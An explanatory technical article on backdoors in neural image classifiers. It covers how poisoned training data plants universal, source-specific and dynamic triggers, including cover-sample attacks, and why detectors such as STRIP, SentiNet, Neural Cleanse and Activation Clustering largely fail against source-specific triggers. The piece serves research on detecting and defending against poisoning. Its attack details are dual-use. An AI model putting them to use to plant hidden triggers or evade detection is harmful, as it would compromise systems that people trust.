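# Statistical detection of source-specific backdoors and the problem of adaptive attacks on run-time defences

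## What a backdoored classifier is and where detection takes place

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph of a face to a person's name. A backdoored classifier does this correctly on ordinary inputs, but an attacker has trained it to assign inputs that carry a secret pattern, the trigger, to a wrong class of the attacker's choosing, the target label. This hidden behaviour is the backdoor. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, give the example of a face-recognition system that works well most of the time but identifies anyone wearing sunglasses of one unusual shape as an authorised person. Testing that system with ordinary photographs will not reveal the backdoor.

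### From an image to class probabilities

The classifiers in question are neural networks. A network receives an image as a list of numbers, the pixel intensities, and passes it through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of one layer as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs $a_{i-1}$ by weights $w_i$, adds constants $b_i$ and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$. Its outputs $a_i$ are called activations. The activations of the second-to-last layer form the representation of the input $x$, written $R(x)$, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A last layer $L$ turns the representation into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

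$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(L(R(x)))$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

A classifier always gives the same answer to two images with the same representation, however different they look. A trigger that changes the answer must therefore change the representation, so statistical detectors look there for traces of the trigger.

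During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many passes through a set of labelled examples to reduce the loss, which measures the mismatch between the network's predictions and the labels. The procedure does not check whether the labels are correct.

### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

An attacker can exploit that gap through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, did this to a face-recognition network trained on a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto various faces, labelled the images with the name of one target person and added them to the training set. The faces had little in common except the sunglasses, so the easiest way for the network to fit the false labels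 was to associate the sunglasses with the target person.

Fifty-seven poisoned images were enough to make the network classify around 90% of the test faces with the sunglasses added as the target person. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs from the intended classes that receive the target label. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained on clean data, and other pairs of glasses did not activate the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports reproducing the sunglasses attack with 97.8% accuracy on clean inputs and an attack success rate of 100%.

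The 57 poisoned images are only about one in ten thousand of the dataset's 600,000, but they are all in one class. The average person in the dataset has some 470 images, so 57 false ones would make up roughly a tenth of a typical target class. Poisoned images are therefore a far larger share of the data when a detector examines the target class separately than when it examines the dataset as a whole, which gives it far more to find.

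The attack also worked with real glasses, though less consistently across wearers. Chen and colleagues photographed five people from five angles. With real sunglasses as the trigger, two of the five passed as the target person in every photograph after 40 poisoned examples, while the success rate for the others stayed below 100% even after 200. These triggers are meant to work on any wearer. Attackers can also build triggers that work only on certain people or that change from image to image.

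### What attackers control and what they know

Chen and colleagues assume a weak attacker, who slips a few examples into the training set and knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. An insider on a data-collection team would be in that position. Tang and colleagues also assume an attacker who controls some data sources but takes no part in the training, although theirs knows the network's architecture and training settings.

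An attacker who controls training can poison the data, change the training settings or set the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues considered a user who outsources training to a dishonest company or downloads a finished model from a public repository. In this setting, the user's only safeguard is to measure the model's accuracy on images held back for testing and reject it if the accuracy is too low. A model with a well-made backdoor passes this test. In one of their experiments, a sticker on a stop sign activated the backdoor, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attacker who also controls training but publishes a pretrained image encoder, a network that produces representations for others to build on. The encoder's backdoor stays dormant until the victim adapts the encoder to a task.

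This difference matters for any detector that works on representations, because a dishonest trainer can shape the representations directly, while a data supplier can influence them only through the examples.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access. A data supplier may know exactly which detector the victim runs, while a dishonest trainer may not. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They list control of training data and of the model under an attacker's capabilities, and awareness of the defences under knowledge. They also point out that a backdoor attacker needs some control over inputs after training, since the trigger has to reach the model in use.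 Tang and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows their defence, but many others do not. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker.

### What defenders ask and what they hold

A defender may want to know whether a model is infected, which class is the target, or whether a particular input carries a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) aims to answer the first two questions, then to reconstruct the trigger and disable the backdoor. Wang and colleagues observe that a user who has no training data, or no other supplier, may have to keep an infected model rather than discard it. Checking each input can then block triggered inputs while the model stays in service.

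Detection can take place offline or at run time. Tang and colleagues describe offline detection as processing a whole collection of images at once to determine which classes are infected. Other offline methods examine only the model. Run-time detection, which many papers call online detection, takes place while the model is in use and checks whether each incoming image is legitimate. It must work quickly and from a single image. But the attacker has to show the trigger to use the backdoor, so a run-time detector will receive a triggered image if an attack occurs, whereas an offline defender who holds only the model may never see one.

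How much an offline defender can examine depends on who trained the model. An organisation that trained its own network on outside data still has the poisoned examples, unmarked among the rest. Tang and colleagues work in this setting, with full access to the data and the representations. A buyer often has much less access. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a government agency that buys a trained model with no right to see the training set, and *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes the defender has only the model.

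Most work falls between these positions and assumes the defender has a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples but none that the defender knows to carry a trigger. Abad and colleagues call having such a clean set a standard assumption, and it is reasonable because anyone who checks a model's accuracy needs these examples. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) still makes this assumption for models that locate objects within a scene. Triggered examples are harder to obtain. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) observe in *STRIP* that the defender cannot guess the trigger, because it can have any shape, size and position, and that an attacker who supplies a model is very unlikely to supply the poisoned data with it.

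This imbalance affects how defenders can set and judge a detector. The true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. With clean examples alone, a defender can choose a threshold that yields, say, a 1% false positive rate, but cannot measure the true positive rate. Researchers can measure it because they also play the attacker. Gao and colleagues set a threshold for a network that reads handwritten digits, aiming for a 1% false positive rate, and then tested the detector on 2,000 digits to which they had added a trigger. It missed 1.85% of them, a true positive rate of 98.15%. (They call the false positive rate the "false rejection rate" and the share of missed triggers the "false acceptance rate".) A defender facing an unknown trigger cannot run this test, and the published rates may not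 apply if that trigger differs from the ones tested.

### The two main test datasets

These tests often use two datasets of small colour images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in 10 classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. GTSRB, the German traffic-sign benchmark, has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, one per type of sign. Gao and colleagues used both at 32 by 32 pixels, with networks that are tiny by current standards, at roughly 300,000 weights or fewer.

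Small datasets let researchers train hundreds of infected models and average the results. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 on GTSRB for a single comparison. But findings from small datasets may not carry over to larger tasks. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. When they reran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, only one suppressed the backdoors while keeping accuracy high.

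### The statistics behind the tests

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose two activations both have the values 1, 2 and 3 across three images. Each deviates from its mean by −1, 0 and 1, and multiplying the paired deviations and averaging gives a covariance of 2/3. If the second activation's values were 3, 2 and 1, the covariance would be −2/3. A covariance matrix $S$ contains the covariance of every pair of activations, with each activation's own variance on the diagonal. For a representation of 512 activations, $S$ has 131,328 distinct entries, so a defender with few clean images can estimate it only roughly.

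The Mahalanobis distance uses this matrix to measure how unusual a point is, given how the data normally vary. For a point $r$ and a mean $\mu$, its square is

$$d^2 = (r-\mu)^T S^{-1} (r-\mu)$$

Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.8, so they usually move together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1.1 and 10. The point (1, −1) is much more unusual because one activation is above its mean while the other is below.

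A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same data are under two explanations. Suppose the data are the values 1, 3, 7 and 9, and the variance is 1 throughout. One explanation is a single normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 5. The squared distances from 5 are 16, 4, 4 and 16, which add up to 40. The other explanation is two groups with means 2 and 8. Each value's squared distance from its own group's mean is 1, for a total of 4. When both explanations share the same covariance, twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between these totals, here 36. The data are therefore $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, times as probable under two groups. Tang and colleagues compute the same difference for the representations in each class, using squared Mahalanobis distances.

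A positive difference proves little by itself, because two fitted means nearly always fit better than one. Even the unremarkable values 4, 5, 5 and 6 give a difference of 1 when split into 4, 5 and 5, 6. The important test is whether one class scores far higher than the others, measured using the median absolute deviation.

Suppose five classes have values of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40. The median is 2, the absolute deviations from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 38, and the median of those deviations is 1. Multiplying this by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data are normal, so the class at 40 gets a score of 38/1.4826, or about 25.6. The ordinary mean and standard deviation work badly here because the extreme value raises them to 9.6 and 15.2, which leaves it only two standard deviations from the mean. Wang and colleagues flag a class when its score exceeds 2, while Tang and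 colleagues, who apply the same method to a different quantity, use a threshold of about 7.4.

The method depends on most classes being clean, which Wang and colleagues state as an assumption. If the five scores were 1, 2, 39, 40 and 41, and the two lowest came from the only clean classes, the median would be 39 and the median absolute deviation 2, so the clean classes would stand out.

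## Universal, source-specific and dynamic triggers

Researchers use overlapping and sometimes conflicting names for triggers that work on anyone, triggers that work only on certain people, and triggers that change from image to image, so it is safest to define each kind by what the classifier outputs.

### Conditions on the output

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the network predicts for an image $x$, $c(x)$ for its true class, $t$ for the target label and $A(x)$ for the image with the trigger added. On clean images, every backdoored classifier should give $f(x) = c(x)$. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, set out separate conditions for triggered images. A universal trigger sends all of them to the target:

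$$f(A(x)) = t \quad \text{for every } x$$

A source-specific trigger does this only for images whose true class belongs to a set $S$ of source classes, and leaves the prediction correct for all others:

$$f(A(x)) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } c(x) \in S \\ c(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tang and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies a corrupt system administrator as the CEO when he wears the trigger, but still correctly identifies anyone else who wears it. Wang and colleagues call such a backdoor "partial" and describe it as less powerful than a "complete" one. It is less powerful for an attacker who wants to let anybody in, but it works just as well for one who only needs to admit the administrator.

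A dynamic trigger varies from image to image. In most such attacks a function $g$ computes a pattern $g(x)$ from the image itself, and the triggered image is $A(x) = x \oplus g(x)$, where $\oplus$ stands for adding the pattern. This describes the pattern and implies nothing about the output. The strict, sample-specific form does add an output condition, which is that a pattern made for one image $x'$ must fail on any other:

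$$f(x \oplus g(x')) = c(x) \quad \text{whenever } x' \neq x$$

Which classes a trigger works on and whether its pattern varies are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Works on every class | Works only on source classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pattern** | Anyone wearing one design of sunglasses passes as the CEO | Only the administrator passes as the CEO, wearing that one design |
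| **Varying pattern** | The pattern changes with each photograph, and anyone can pass as the CEO | The pattern changes with each photograph, and only the administrator can pass as the CEO |

Some papers blur the question of which source classes a backdoor works on with the question of whether its trigger varies between images. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists universal, partial and dynamic backdoors as parallel categories and defines a partial backdoor as one whose triggered images all share the same trigger. This scheme has no name for a source-specific backdoor with dynamic triggers. Mo and colleagues later introduced an attack of this kind, called SSDT.

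### Cover samples and the targeted contamination attack

Poisoning images from only one class does not produce a source-specific trigger. Using the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, Tang and colleagues pasted a box-shaped trigger onto 200 images of one type of sign, about 0.5% of the training data, and gave these images the target label. The trained network assigned 99.6% of triggered images from that source class to the target, but it also did so for 54.6% of triggered images from all classes, although no other type of sign carried the box in the training data.

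Adding source classes, with 200 poisoned images from each, raised the share of all triggered images classified as the target class to 69.6% with two source classes, 83.1% with five and 95.8% with ten. The number of source classes mattered more than the number of poisoned images, since 2,000 images from a single class raised the share only to 67.1%.

The spread comes from the training data, in which every image with the box had the target label. The rule "a box means the target" therefore fitted the data as well as "a box on this sign means the target", and it was simpler. To check what the network had learned, Tang and colleagues put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class. The network trained on 200 poisoned images from one class assigned 98.7% of these random images to the target. They concluded that it recognised the trigger separately from the sign, a property they call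 trigger dominance. The dominance was incomplete in this network, since the trigger determined only a little over half of the predictions when the image contained a real sign.

Cover samples are training images from classes other than the source class that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Tang and colleagues' targeted contamination attack (TaCT) combines them with mislabelled images from the source class. To fit both sets of images, the network has to use the sign as well as the trigger. The attacker only needs to be able to contribute training data.

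A source-specific backdoor needs few cover samples. In the next experiment, mislabelled images from one source class made up 2% of the GTSRB training data, or roughly 800 images. With cover samples at 0.1%, or roughly 40 images, the network assigned 97.0% of triggered source-class images to the target and misclassified 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. Without cover samples, the network had assigned about 60% of all triggered images to the target after training with 600 to 1,000 poisoned images from one class. Increasing the cover samples to 0.6% reduced the misclassification rate for other classes to 4.8%, and increasing them to 1% reduced it only to 4.7%. The success rate on the source class stayed between 96.3% and 98.0% throughout.

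None of these networks satisfies the formal condition for a source-specific trigger, which requires zero leakage, and the network with a 95.8% share does not quite satisfy the condition for a universal one. Source-specificity is a matter of degree, described by both the success rate within the source classes and the leakage outside them. The lowest leakage figures may overstate the backdoor's effect. If they count all errors, not only those that match the target label, much of the 4.7% could be ordinary error, since the same network misclassified 3.5% of clean images.

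A single success rate can make an effective source-specific backdoor look like a failed attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate as the probability that a triggered test image receives the target label, with no restriction to source classes. If all 43 GTSRB classes were equally common, a TaCT backdoor with 98.0% success on its one source class and 4.7% on the others would score about 7% by that definition. Detectors that search for a pattern able to convert most images have a similar problem, because a TaCT trigger does not convert most images.

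### Triggers that change with the image

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) assumes an attacker who controls the whole training process. The attacker trains the classifier together with a generator, a network that takes an image and produces a trigger pattern for it. About one training image in ten receives its own pattern and the target label. Another one in ten receives a pattern generated for a different image and keeps its correct label, and the rest are unchanged.

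Images with mismatched patterns train the network to ignore a trigger meant for a different image, just as cover samples in TaCT train it to ignore the trigger on images outside the source class.

The generator could still defeat the purpose by producing nearly the same pattern every time. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran add a term to the training loss for each pair of images $x$ and $x'$:

$$\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert}$$

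The loss term grows when the generator gives two different images similar patterns, so training makes the patterns differ. Without this term, the generator reportedly learns to produce the same trigger for every image.

They check the result with a cross-trigger test, which adds one image's trigger to another and measures how often the classifier still gives the correct class. This cross-trigger accuracy was 95.25% on handwritten digits, 88.16% on CIFAR-10 and 96.80% on GTSRB, while triggers on their own images succeeded more than 99% of the time. Ma, Wang and colleagues reran the attack with the published code and added two datasets of larger images:

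| Dataset | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Cross-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 93.9% | 88.6% |
| GTSRB | 99.7% | 99.2% | 96.1% |
| VGGFace (100 people) | 98.5% | 89.8% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 99.5% | 83.5% | 81.3% |

Cross-trigger accuracy ranges from 81% to 96%, but it is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy. It is lowest on ImageNet mainly because the task is hard, and a mismatched trigger lowered accuracy there by only 2.2 percentage points. The largest drop was 7.3 points, on faces. Non-reusability is thus also a matter of degree, though in these experiments a mismatched trigger seldom changed the prediction.

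Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, assume an attacker with much less access, who can only poison the training data and knows nothing about the network or its training. The attack uses image steganography. An encoder network hides a short string, such as the name of the target label, in each poisoned image as faint noise. The noise depends on the image, so the same string produces a different pattern in each one. A classifier trained on these images, all given the target label, learns to associate the string with that label. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.5% on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% on the faces of 100 celebrities. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

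Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if no two images receive the same trigger. This definition does not require each trigger to work only on its own image. In their cross-trigger test, noise made for a different image activated the backdoor 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on faces. Li and colleagues suggest that faces share most of their features, which would let the learned trigger generalise. The training data may also have contributed, because their poisoned set contained no images with mismatched noise and correct labels, so the network was never trained to ignore a trigger made for another image. Ma, Wang and colleagues describe both this attack and the input-aware one as having triggers that no other image can reuse, which is wrong for the face experiment.

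*Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) describes a later attack whose triggers reportedly do fail on images other than the ones they were made for, although the network that generates them can be reused across datasets.

A dynamic trigger prevents a defender from moving the pattern to another image, but it does not by itself make the prediction depend on what the image shows. When Li and colleagues encoded the string into 1,000 images of random noise, the two classifiers assigned 100% and 99.9% of them to the target. Tang and colleagues found a similar result for images with a trigger and no sign.

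### Cases that strain the definitions

The word "dynamic" also covers triggers that can be reused on any image. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues fill a small patch with random pixel values and place it at a random position from a permitted set. They train the network so that any such patch, at any permitted position, sends any image to the target, and report success rates of nearly 100%. The patch does not depend on the image, so one taken from one image also works on another. Judged by its outputs, this is a universal backdoor with a very large set of triggers. Wang and colleagues built a smaller version, in which an identical white square at each of nine positions on traffic signs sent over 90% of images to the same target. Ma, Wang and colleagues leave Salem and colleagues' attack out of their tests partly because its triggers are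 not sample-specific.

In an all-to-all attack, the target label depends on the true class. With $K$ classes numbered from 0, a common choice is to move each image to the next class:

$$f(A(x)) = (c(x) + 1) \bmod K$$

An all-to-all backdoor can use one fixed trigger that works on every class, so in one sense the trigger is universal. But it is not dominant, because the network must still recognise the object to give the intended wrong label. A triggered cat and a triggered dog receive different labels, so the trigger alone cannot determine the prediction. An all-to-all backdoor is equivalent to $K$ source-specific backdoors that share a trigger, each with its own target.

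A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary objects, with no fixed pattern to detect. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) train a face-recognition network to report person C whenever persons A and B appear together. Any photographs of the two can serve as the trigger. The attack succeeded on 86.3% of images that showed only A and B, and on 81.7% of images where the pair appeared in the background of somebody else's photograph.

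Whether this attack is universal or source-specific depends on what counts as the trigger. If the trigger is the pair, the attack is close to universal, because the pair overrides whoever else is in the picture. If the trigger is B's face, the attack looks source-specific, with A as the source class. The image's true class can't decide between these readings, because an image of A and B together has no single true class.

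Lin and colleagues also add correctly labelled "mixed samples", made by combining two images of the same class. Pasting images together leaves a visible edge, and in a CIFAR-10 experiment without mixed samples, the network learned this edge as the trigger instead of the combination of objects. Mixed samples contain the edge without that combination, so they have a narrower purpose than TaCT's cover samples, which are similar but contain the complete trigger.

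*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor that is neither universal nor source-specific. For example, sunglasses might make the network misidentify a person only if that person is also smiling, whoever it is. Each class then contains some images on which the trigger works and others on which it fails. One could call the combination of sunglasses and a smile the trigger and classify the backdoor as universal, as one could with Lin and colleagues' pair of faces. Ma, Qiu and colleagues treat only the sunglasses as the trigger, because the attacker adds them, while the smile is an innocent feature that many images already have. The distinction matters in practice for any detector that compares whole classes, because whether this trigger works does not depend on an image's class. They also made a trigger that works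 only on images that have the chosen feature and come from chosen classes.

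## Detectors that rely on the trigger overriding the image

SentiNet, Activation Clustering, Neural Cleanse and STRIP date from 2018 and 2019, when most published attacks used universal triggers. All four detectors do well on universal triggers and far worse on source-specific ones. Later work still uses them for comparison, and *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), a study of how compressing a network affects backdoor defences, includes three of them.

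### The argument from stable predictions

These detectors assume that the trigger is dominant, meaning that the network will still predict the target label after a defender drastically changes the rest of the image, as long as the trigger survives. The prediction for an ordinary image depends on the object it shows, so damaging the object should change the prediction or make the network less certain. A prediction that stays the same through drastic changes is therefore evidence of a trigger.

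Gao and colleagues describe this kind of detection as turning the attacker's strength into a weakness. A trigger that works on any face, from any angle and in any light is more useful to an attacker but also easier to detect.

A universal trigger works on ordinary images of every class, while a dominant one also works on images that belong to no class, such as two blended photographs. Poisoning tends to make a trigger dominant without any special effort by the attacker, as the trigger's success on random images showed.

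Tang and colleagues also found signs that the trigger dominated the network's representations of images. They projected these representations onto the two directions in which the data varied most. In a backdoored network, triggered images of two different traffic signs overlapped, because the trigger affected the representation more than the sign did. The triggered images stayed apart from clean images of the target class, although the network gave both the same label.

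The argument fails if the trigger does not override the image, as with source-specific triggers. It also fails if the changes destroy the trigger or if predictions for ordinary images are stable too. Both of these problems appear in tests with universal triggers.

### STRIP: blending the input with other images

STRIP, the run-time detector that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks an incoming image in four steps:

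1. Draw $N$ images at random from the defender's clean set.
2. Blend each one with the incoming image, like a double exposure.
3. Run the network on the $N$ blends and compute the entropy of each prediction.
4. Average the entropies and flag the incoming image if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the network gives blend $n$ the probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_M$ for the $M$ classes, the entropy of that prediction and the average over all blends are

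$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i \qquad\qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, 1 when two classes have half each, and about 3.32 when ten classes share it equally. A prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another has an entropy of 0.08.

In one example, Gao and colleagues blended a handwritten 8 with other digits. Without a trigger, the predicted digit varied from blend to blend. When they added a small square in the corner, the trigger for a network with the target label 7, the network classified every blend as a 7.

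They describe $H$ as a measure of how much the predicted classes vary, but the formula measures how uncertain the network is, on average, about each blend. If a network confidently assigned 100 blends to ten different digits, the predictions would vary widely, yet $H$ would be close to 0 and STRIP would flag the image. This is probably uncommon, since a mixture of two objects usually leaves a network undecided. It may matter for handwritten digits, where clean images had an average entropy of only about 0.2 and STRIP made most of its errors.

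The defender sets the threshold using clean images alone. For one trigger on CIFAR-10, the entropies of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and Gao and colleagues treat such values as normally distributed. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean, so a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of

$$0.97 - 2.326 \times 0.30 \approx 0.27$$

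The published threshold is 0.28, and rounding of the mean and standard deviation could explain the difference. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.5% moves the threshold to about 0.20.

In this experiment, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was less than 0.00000001, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. STRIP also missed no triggered images on the traffic signs of GTSRB. The margin is smaller for handwritten digits, where the entropy of clean images has a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. A defender who wanted a false positive rate of 0.05% would get a threshold below zero. Entropy cannot be negative, so STRIP would never flag anything.

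STRIP is fast enough for many uses. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough and took about 6.1 milliseconds to process, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. The method needs only the network's output probabilities, so it also works when the defender cannot see inside the network.

An attacker who blends the trigger into the image must leave it strong enough to work. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 with a small trigger made 90% transparent, and it missed only 0.10% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It missed none when the trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty, 70% transparent and covering the whole image.

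Later results are less favourable to STRIP. *NCCR* (2025) retested it on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with a larger network, ResNet-34. STRIP scored 0.98 to 0.99 on small patches, but only 0.63 to 0.74 on three triggers spread across the image: a blended picture, a wave pattern and a simulated reflection. Blending in another photograph, as STRIP does, probably disrupts a faint, widespread pattern more than a solid patch. The result for blended pictures seems to conflict with the Hello Kitty experiment, perhaps because the triggers differed in strength or the networks differed in size. Either way, a trigger that works on every class can still escape STRIP.

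### SentiNet: moving the trigger to other images

STRIP keeps the trigger in place and changes the image around it, whereas SentiNet cuts out the part of the image that might be a trigger and pastes it onto other images. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) designed SentiNet for what they call localised universal attacks, in which a small object or sticker causes the same wrong prediction in any scene.

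SentiNet finds the suspicious region with Grad-CAM, which maps how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. This map can include harmless parts of the image, so SentiNet also finds other classes that the image might contain and removes the areas that support them. It then pastes the remaining region onto clean test images (100 in the experiments) and counts how many of their predictions change to match that of the original image.

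A large region can change many predictions just by covering the objects underneath, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in the same area and records the network's average confidence. If the region is small, the network can still recognise the objects around the noise, so its confidence stays high. If a region changes many predictions but noise in the same area leaves confidence high, the region is likely to be a trigger. The defender sets the boundary for both measures from clean images and so needs no triggered examples.

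SentiNet detected 365 of the 368 successful attacks on a backdoored face-recognition network, with a false positive rate below 1%. It did worse on a road-sign network trained to classify stop signs bearing a yellow flower as warning signs, detecting 85.0% of attacks with a false positive rate of 13.1%. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to coarse Grad-CAM maps. The training data may also have contributed, because the attacker had poisoned only stop signs and a trigger learned from one class does not always work on the others.

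Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their anomaly test assumes a successful attack changes the predictions for images from different classes, so triggers that are not universal may require a different test. Large triggers are also a problem because the noise then hides too much of the object, which lowers confidence for both triggered and clean images.

### Neural Cleanse: searching for a universal shortcut

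Neural Cleanse, from 2019, examines the network itself and needs no triggered image. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would move clean images of every other class into that class. Wang and colleagues reason that a backdoor makes this change much smaller for its target class. If a trigger covering 16 pixels sends any image to class $t$, then changing at most 16 pixels is enough to move images into $t$, while classes without a backdoor should need much larger changes.

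The search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which specifies how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, to minimise

$$\ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images $x$. The first term is the loss for failing to reach class $t$. The second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern converts more than 99% of the clean images. They then compare mask sizes across classes and flag any class whose mask is unusually small, using the median absolute deviation.

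In tests, the method distinguished all six backdoored networks from the matching clean ones. Every backdoored network had a class with an anomaly score above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. The reconstructed triggers often resembled the real ones, but the search found smaller triggers where those also worked. For one face-recognition network, it found a mask of size 171 that had the same effect as a 576-pixel trigger.

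Neural Cleanse produced some false positives even with universal triggers. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged 23 clean classes along with the target. It could also miss large triggers. On GTSRB, when the trigger was a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, the target class's mask was about as big as those of the clean classes, so the target no longer stood out.

Neural Cleanse depends more directly than STRIP on the trigger overriding the image, because its search only accepts patterns that convert nearly every image to the target class. A trigger that works on images from only one of 43 classes cannot meet that requirement, however small it is.

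### Activation Clustering: splitting a class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) describe Activation Clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The method examines the training data after the model has been trained. It collects the model's representations of all training images in each class and reduces them to ten dimensions. It then uses the k-means algorithm to split each class into two groups, so that every image is closer to the centre of its own group than to that of the other. If an attacker has poisoned the class, one group should contain the triggered images.

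The algorithm divides clean classes too, so the defender must decide whether a split is suspicious. One option is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as the groups become tighter and farther apart. Another is to retrain the network without one of the groups and then classify the images left out. If those images were poisoned, the retrained network should assign them to their true class instead of the attacker's target. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found retraining more reliable, though it takes more computation. In their tests, silhouette scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones, so the two ranges overlapped.

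With 10% poisoned data, the method separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation came mostly from what the network had computed. The method's accuracy was 100% on a small traffic-sign dataset and a set of film reviews.

Tang and colleagues list Activation Clustering among the detectors that rely on the trigger dominating the image, but its stated premise is weaker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues expect a triggered image to activate features of both its source class and the trigger, and a clean image of the target class to activate features of the target. The two groups could therefore separate even if the trigger did not override the image's other features.

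Their experiment with digits supports this, because it used an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger is not dominant. Activation Clustering can thus detect at least one kind of backdoor without a dominant trigger, though the dataset was very easy. Some of the other attacks also used chosen source classes, such as stop signs, but none included cover samples.

### Results on source-specific triggers

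Tang and colleagues tested all four detectors against TaCT, their source-specific attack. For GTSRB, they used 800 mislabelled images from one source class and 400 cover samples from two others. To test Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering, they trained 1,376 backdoored networks, covering every target class with 32 trigger variants. They tested STRIP and SentiNet on 4,000 images, half of which contained the trigger.

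The table gives each detector's false positive rate when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks. For STRIP and SentiNet, this is the share of clean images they flag, and for the two offline detectors, it is the share of clean classes.

| Detector | GTSRB, universal trigger | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, universal trigger | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
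| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.36% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |

On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse did no better than a detector that flags 95% of cases at random, which would catch 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 95%. The other three did slightly better than chance there, but a detector that rejects three in four clean images is unusable. On CIFAR-10, STRIP and Activation Clustering did much better, though they still flagged about one in five clean images or classes.

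On CIFAR-10, raising the detection target to 99% of attacks increased STRIP's false positive rate from 21.6% to 71.8% and Activation Clustering's from 21.1% to 47.8%. With universal triggers, both rates stayed at 0%.

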